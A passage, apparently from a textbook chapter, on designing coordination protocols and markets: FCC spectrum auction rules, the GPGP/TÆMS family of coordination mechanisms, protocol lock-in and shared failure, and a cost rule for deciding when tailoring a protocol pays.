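In 1993, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction licences to use radio frequencies. A licence is often worth more to a company that also holds licences for neighbouring areas or frequencies. In Roth's example, a bidder values licences A and B at $100 million each if it gets both, but values either one alone at $50 million.

Selling the licences one at a time would create what economists call the exposure problem for this bidder. If it pays $80 million for A and a rival then buys B for $160 million, it loses $30 million. If it never bids more than $50 million for either licence, it could lose them to two firms that value them at $60 million each. The licences would then produce $120 million of value instead of $200 million.

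The FCC adopted a design that the economists Preston McAfee, Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson had proposed for two telephone companies. It sells many licences at once over several rounds, and bidding stays open on all of them until nobody wants to raise any bid. A company can therefore change its plans if one licence in a combination becomes too expensive. The rules reduce the number of licences a company may bid on later if it bids on too few now, to stop bidders from waiting to see what others do.

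Some details required technical knowledge. Two-way pagers, for example, needed a quiet frequency for the weak signal from the handset and could use a noisy one for the powerful central transmitter. The FCC sold these frequencies in pairs, so bidders didn't have to assemble the pairs themselves.

The VCG mechanism can accept a separate value for every combination, but it would have suited this problem badly. Bidders could have faced too many combinations to value, and they didn't know what licences for new services would be worth. In such auctions, the winner is often the bidder that overestimated the value most. Open bidding lets companies learn from one another's bids. After an auction in New Zealand, officials also worried that the public would object if a company paid less than it had bid, as winners routinely do under VCG.

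In laboratory tests, the simultaneous auction became less efficient as combinations of licences became more valuable to bidders, while an auction that accepted bids on whole packages was largely unaffected. However, the package auction took many more rounds, and package bidding can favour large bidders. For example, if a national company bids 100 for two licences, two regional firms that value one each at 60 could outbid it together. But each would like the other to pay more, and if both stop at 45, the national company wins. In 2002, the FCC planned to let each bidder name up to a dozen packages.

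An Australian licence auction went badly wrong because its rules omitted one detail, a penalty for withdrawing a winning bid. If the winner withdrew, the next-highest bid won. One newcomer had made the highest bid and the next several below it. By withdrawing them one by one, it bought two licences for far less than its original winning bids. To prevent this, the FCC's rules required a winner that withdrew to pay for any fall in the price.

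Custom designs can also fail. The designers of California's electricity market freed wholesale prices while regulators held down retail prices. Wholesale prices then rose far above retail prices and nearly bankrupted utilities.

### When custom design costs too much

The residency match and the spectrum auctions each took about a year to design. That much time is reasonable for a market worth billions of dollars, but not for two delivery robots that meet once in a corridor. Some problems also arise too suddenly for anyone to design a protocol in time. No protocol can be best for every possible problem, as the no-free-lunch argument shows, but tailoring one to a particular problem may still not be worth the effort.

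With a common protocol, agents with many partners also have fewer protocols to learn. If each pair among 20 companies designed its own protocol, there would be 190 protocols, and each company's agents would have to know 19 of them. If all 20 shared one protocol, each company's agents would need to know only that one.

In *Reflections on the Nature of Multi-Agent Coordination and Its Implications*, Lesser (1998) makes a similar argument about large groups of agents built by many designers. With a general framework, designers can write less special-purpose code and don't need to be experts in coordination. But every agent has to describe its tasks in the framework's terms, even for simple problems, and the description may leave out useful knowledge. Lesser therefore wanted designers to be able to add strategies for particular domains.

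### A family of mechanisms

Generalized Partial Global Planning (GPGP) is a compromise between using one fixed protocol and designing a new one for every problem. In *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms*, Decker and Lesser (1995) describe it as a set of mechanisms that designers can turn on or off separately. Each mechanism responds to a particular feature of the agents' tasks, regardless of domain.

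The agents describe their tasks in a language called TÆMS. Each possible action has a duration and a quality, and larger tasks combine smaller ones. A task that requires all its parts has the quality of its worst part, while a task that requires only one has the quality of its best. The agents can also describe how tasks affect each other. In a hospital, for example, a technician may have to take an X-ray before a surgeon can operate, while an early blood test may make the operation quicker without being required.

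| Feature of the tasks | What the mechanism does |
|---|---|
| An agent can't see related tasks that belong to another | The agents share the relevant parts of their plans |
| Another agent needs a result | The agent that has the result sends it |
| Several agents could do the same task | They choose one at random to do it |
| One agent's task must come before another's | The first agent commits to a deadline |
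| One agent's task would help with another's | The first agent commits to a deadline, but can drop it more easily |

Each agent has its own scheduler, which treats these commitments as constraints. In one example, an agent promises itself that it will finish a task by time 7 and tells its partner to expect the result by time 8, because messages take one unit of time to arrive.

Decker and Lesser tested GPGP on 300 randomly generated sets of tasks. With all five mechanisms on, the agents achieved 85% of the quality of a central scheduler that knew everything, and 1.14 times that of agents that only broadcast their results. The broadcasting agents did just as well in 71% of cases, but these tests had few dependencies and little time pressure, which favoured the broadcasting agents.

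In another experiment, Decker and Lesser ran all 72 combinations of settings in 63 environments and grouped them into five styles, from agents that never communicated to agents that used every mechanism. They also ran separate tests to find out when particular mechanisms were worth using:

- As more tasks required all their parts, the full set of mechanisms beat simple broadcasting more often.
- When agents could do many of the same tasks, the full set avoided a lot of duplicated work.
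- An extra mechanism for sharing information about workloads made agents more likely to finish early when the duplicated tasks were unevenly spread among them.
- Commitments to merely helpful tasks made no difference to quality in 132 of 234 cases, but improved it overall in the rest.

These results support choosing mechanisms by the structure of the tasks rather than their subject. But they come from simulations with cooperative agents that never lie, so they don't show that GPGP could run an auction. Designers still have to write code that detects how tasks in a new domain are related.

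Lesser, Decker and colleagues (2004), in *Evolution of the GPGP/TÆMS Domain-Independent Coordination Framework*, describe later uses of GPGP, including a backpack maker's supply chain and simulated aircraft servicing, in which one team can't refuel a plane while another is rearming it. They say GPGP suits tasks long enough to justify the time agents spend coordinating. The original version had no mechanism for sharing scarce resources, so they added one. A family of mechanisms can also miss important features, but designers can add what is missing without replacing the whole system.

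### Lock-in and shared failure

A protocol that everybody uses may be hard to replace, even with a better one. Suppose that when two agents meet, each gets 1 if both use the old protocol, 1.5 if both use a new one, and 0 if their protocols differ. An agent gains by switching only if more than 40% of its partners have already switched, so every agent may wait for the others to switch first, as in a Stag Hunt.

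Switching protocols is easier if agents can run both. If running the second protocol lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 per meeting, adding it is worthwhile once 20% of partners have done so, and an agent that adds it too early loses only 0.1 per meeting. A central operator can instead switch everyone at once, as the residency clearinghouse did.

The history of clearinghouses suggests that lock-in is a risk but often temporary. Roth lists seven that used unstable methods, and five did not last. The two that survived were small, and each matched graduates of a single medical school with jobs in its own teaching hospitals. But couples began leaving the residency match in the 1970s and didn't get a suitable rule until 1983. A worldwide protocol with no central operator could take much longer to fix.

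The other risk is that a flaw in a common protocol could cause failures everywhere at once. Suppose 100 markets each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they use different protocols and fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they share a protocol and its flaw, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together.

More people will test a common protocol, and one repair can fix every copy. In early spectrum auctions, for example, companies used the last three digits of their bids to send one another messages about particular licences. The FCC dealt with this in 1997 by allowing only preset bid amounts. But even if better testing reduced the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, a failure would still take down all 100 markets at once. This may be worse than a few scattered failures if the markets serve as backups for one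 another. Several independent versions of the software would protect against programming errors, but agents need a different protocol to fall back on if the rules themselves are flawed.

### Comparing the costs

A designer can decide whether to tailor a protocol by comparing two amounts. Let $n$ be the number of times agents will face the problem, $\ell$ the value they lose each time by using a general protocol instead of a tailored one, and $D$ the cost of designing the tailored protocol and teaching it to them. Tailoring pays if

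$$n\ell > D$$

The figures below are purely illustrative:

| Problem | Uses ($n$) | Loss per use ($\ell$) | Total loss ($n\ell$) | Cost of tailoring ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National job match | 200,000 placements | $100 | $20 million | $2 million |
| Spectrum auction | 1 sale | $50 million | $50 million | $3 million |
| Warehouse robots | 10,000 jobs | $2 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| One-off meeting | 1 meeting | $5 | $5 | $500 |

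Tailoring is worth its cost for the job match and the auction, but not for the warehouse or the meeting. A family of mechanisms might still help the warehouse. If choosing a suitable combination costs $3,000 and recovers 60% of the loss, the warehouse gains a net $9,000. Protocols that agents write themselves could make full tailoring worthwhile there too. If they cut its cost to $5,000, the warehouse would gain a net $15,000.

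Designers often don't know $n$ or $\ell$ in advance, but they can start with a general protocol, track the losses, and pay for a tailored one once the losses add up to its cost. At the original price of $30,000, the warehouse would wait for 15,000 jobs. If it closed after 10,000, it would have been right not to tailor. If it handled 100,000, it would spend $60,000 in total, compared with $30,000 if it tailored immediately and $200,000 if it never did. If the tailored protocol removes the whole loss, this rule never costs more than twice the cheapest choice in hindsight.

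The rule works only if designers can see the losses. Couples who left the residency match were easy to notice, but customers who overpay because of a price-fixing protocol may not be. The rule also doesn't suit a one-time sale, for which designers have to estimate the loss beforehand, for example by testing both protocols in a laboratory, as economists did with package bidding.
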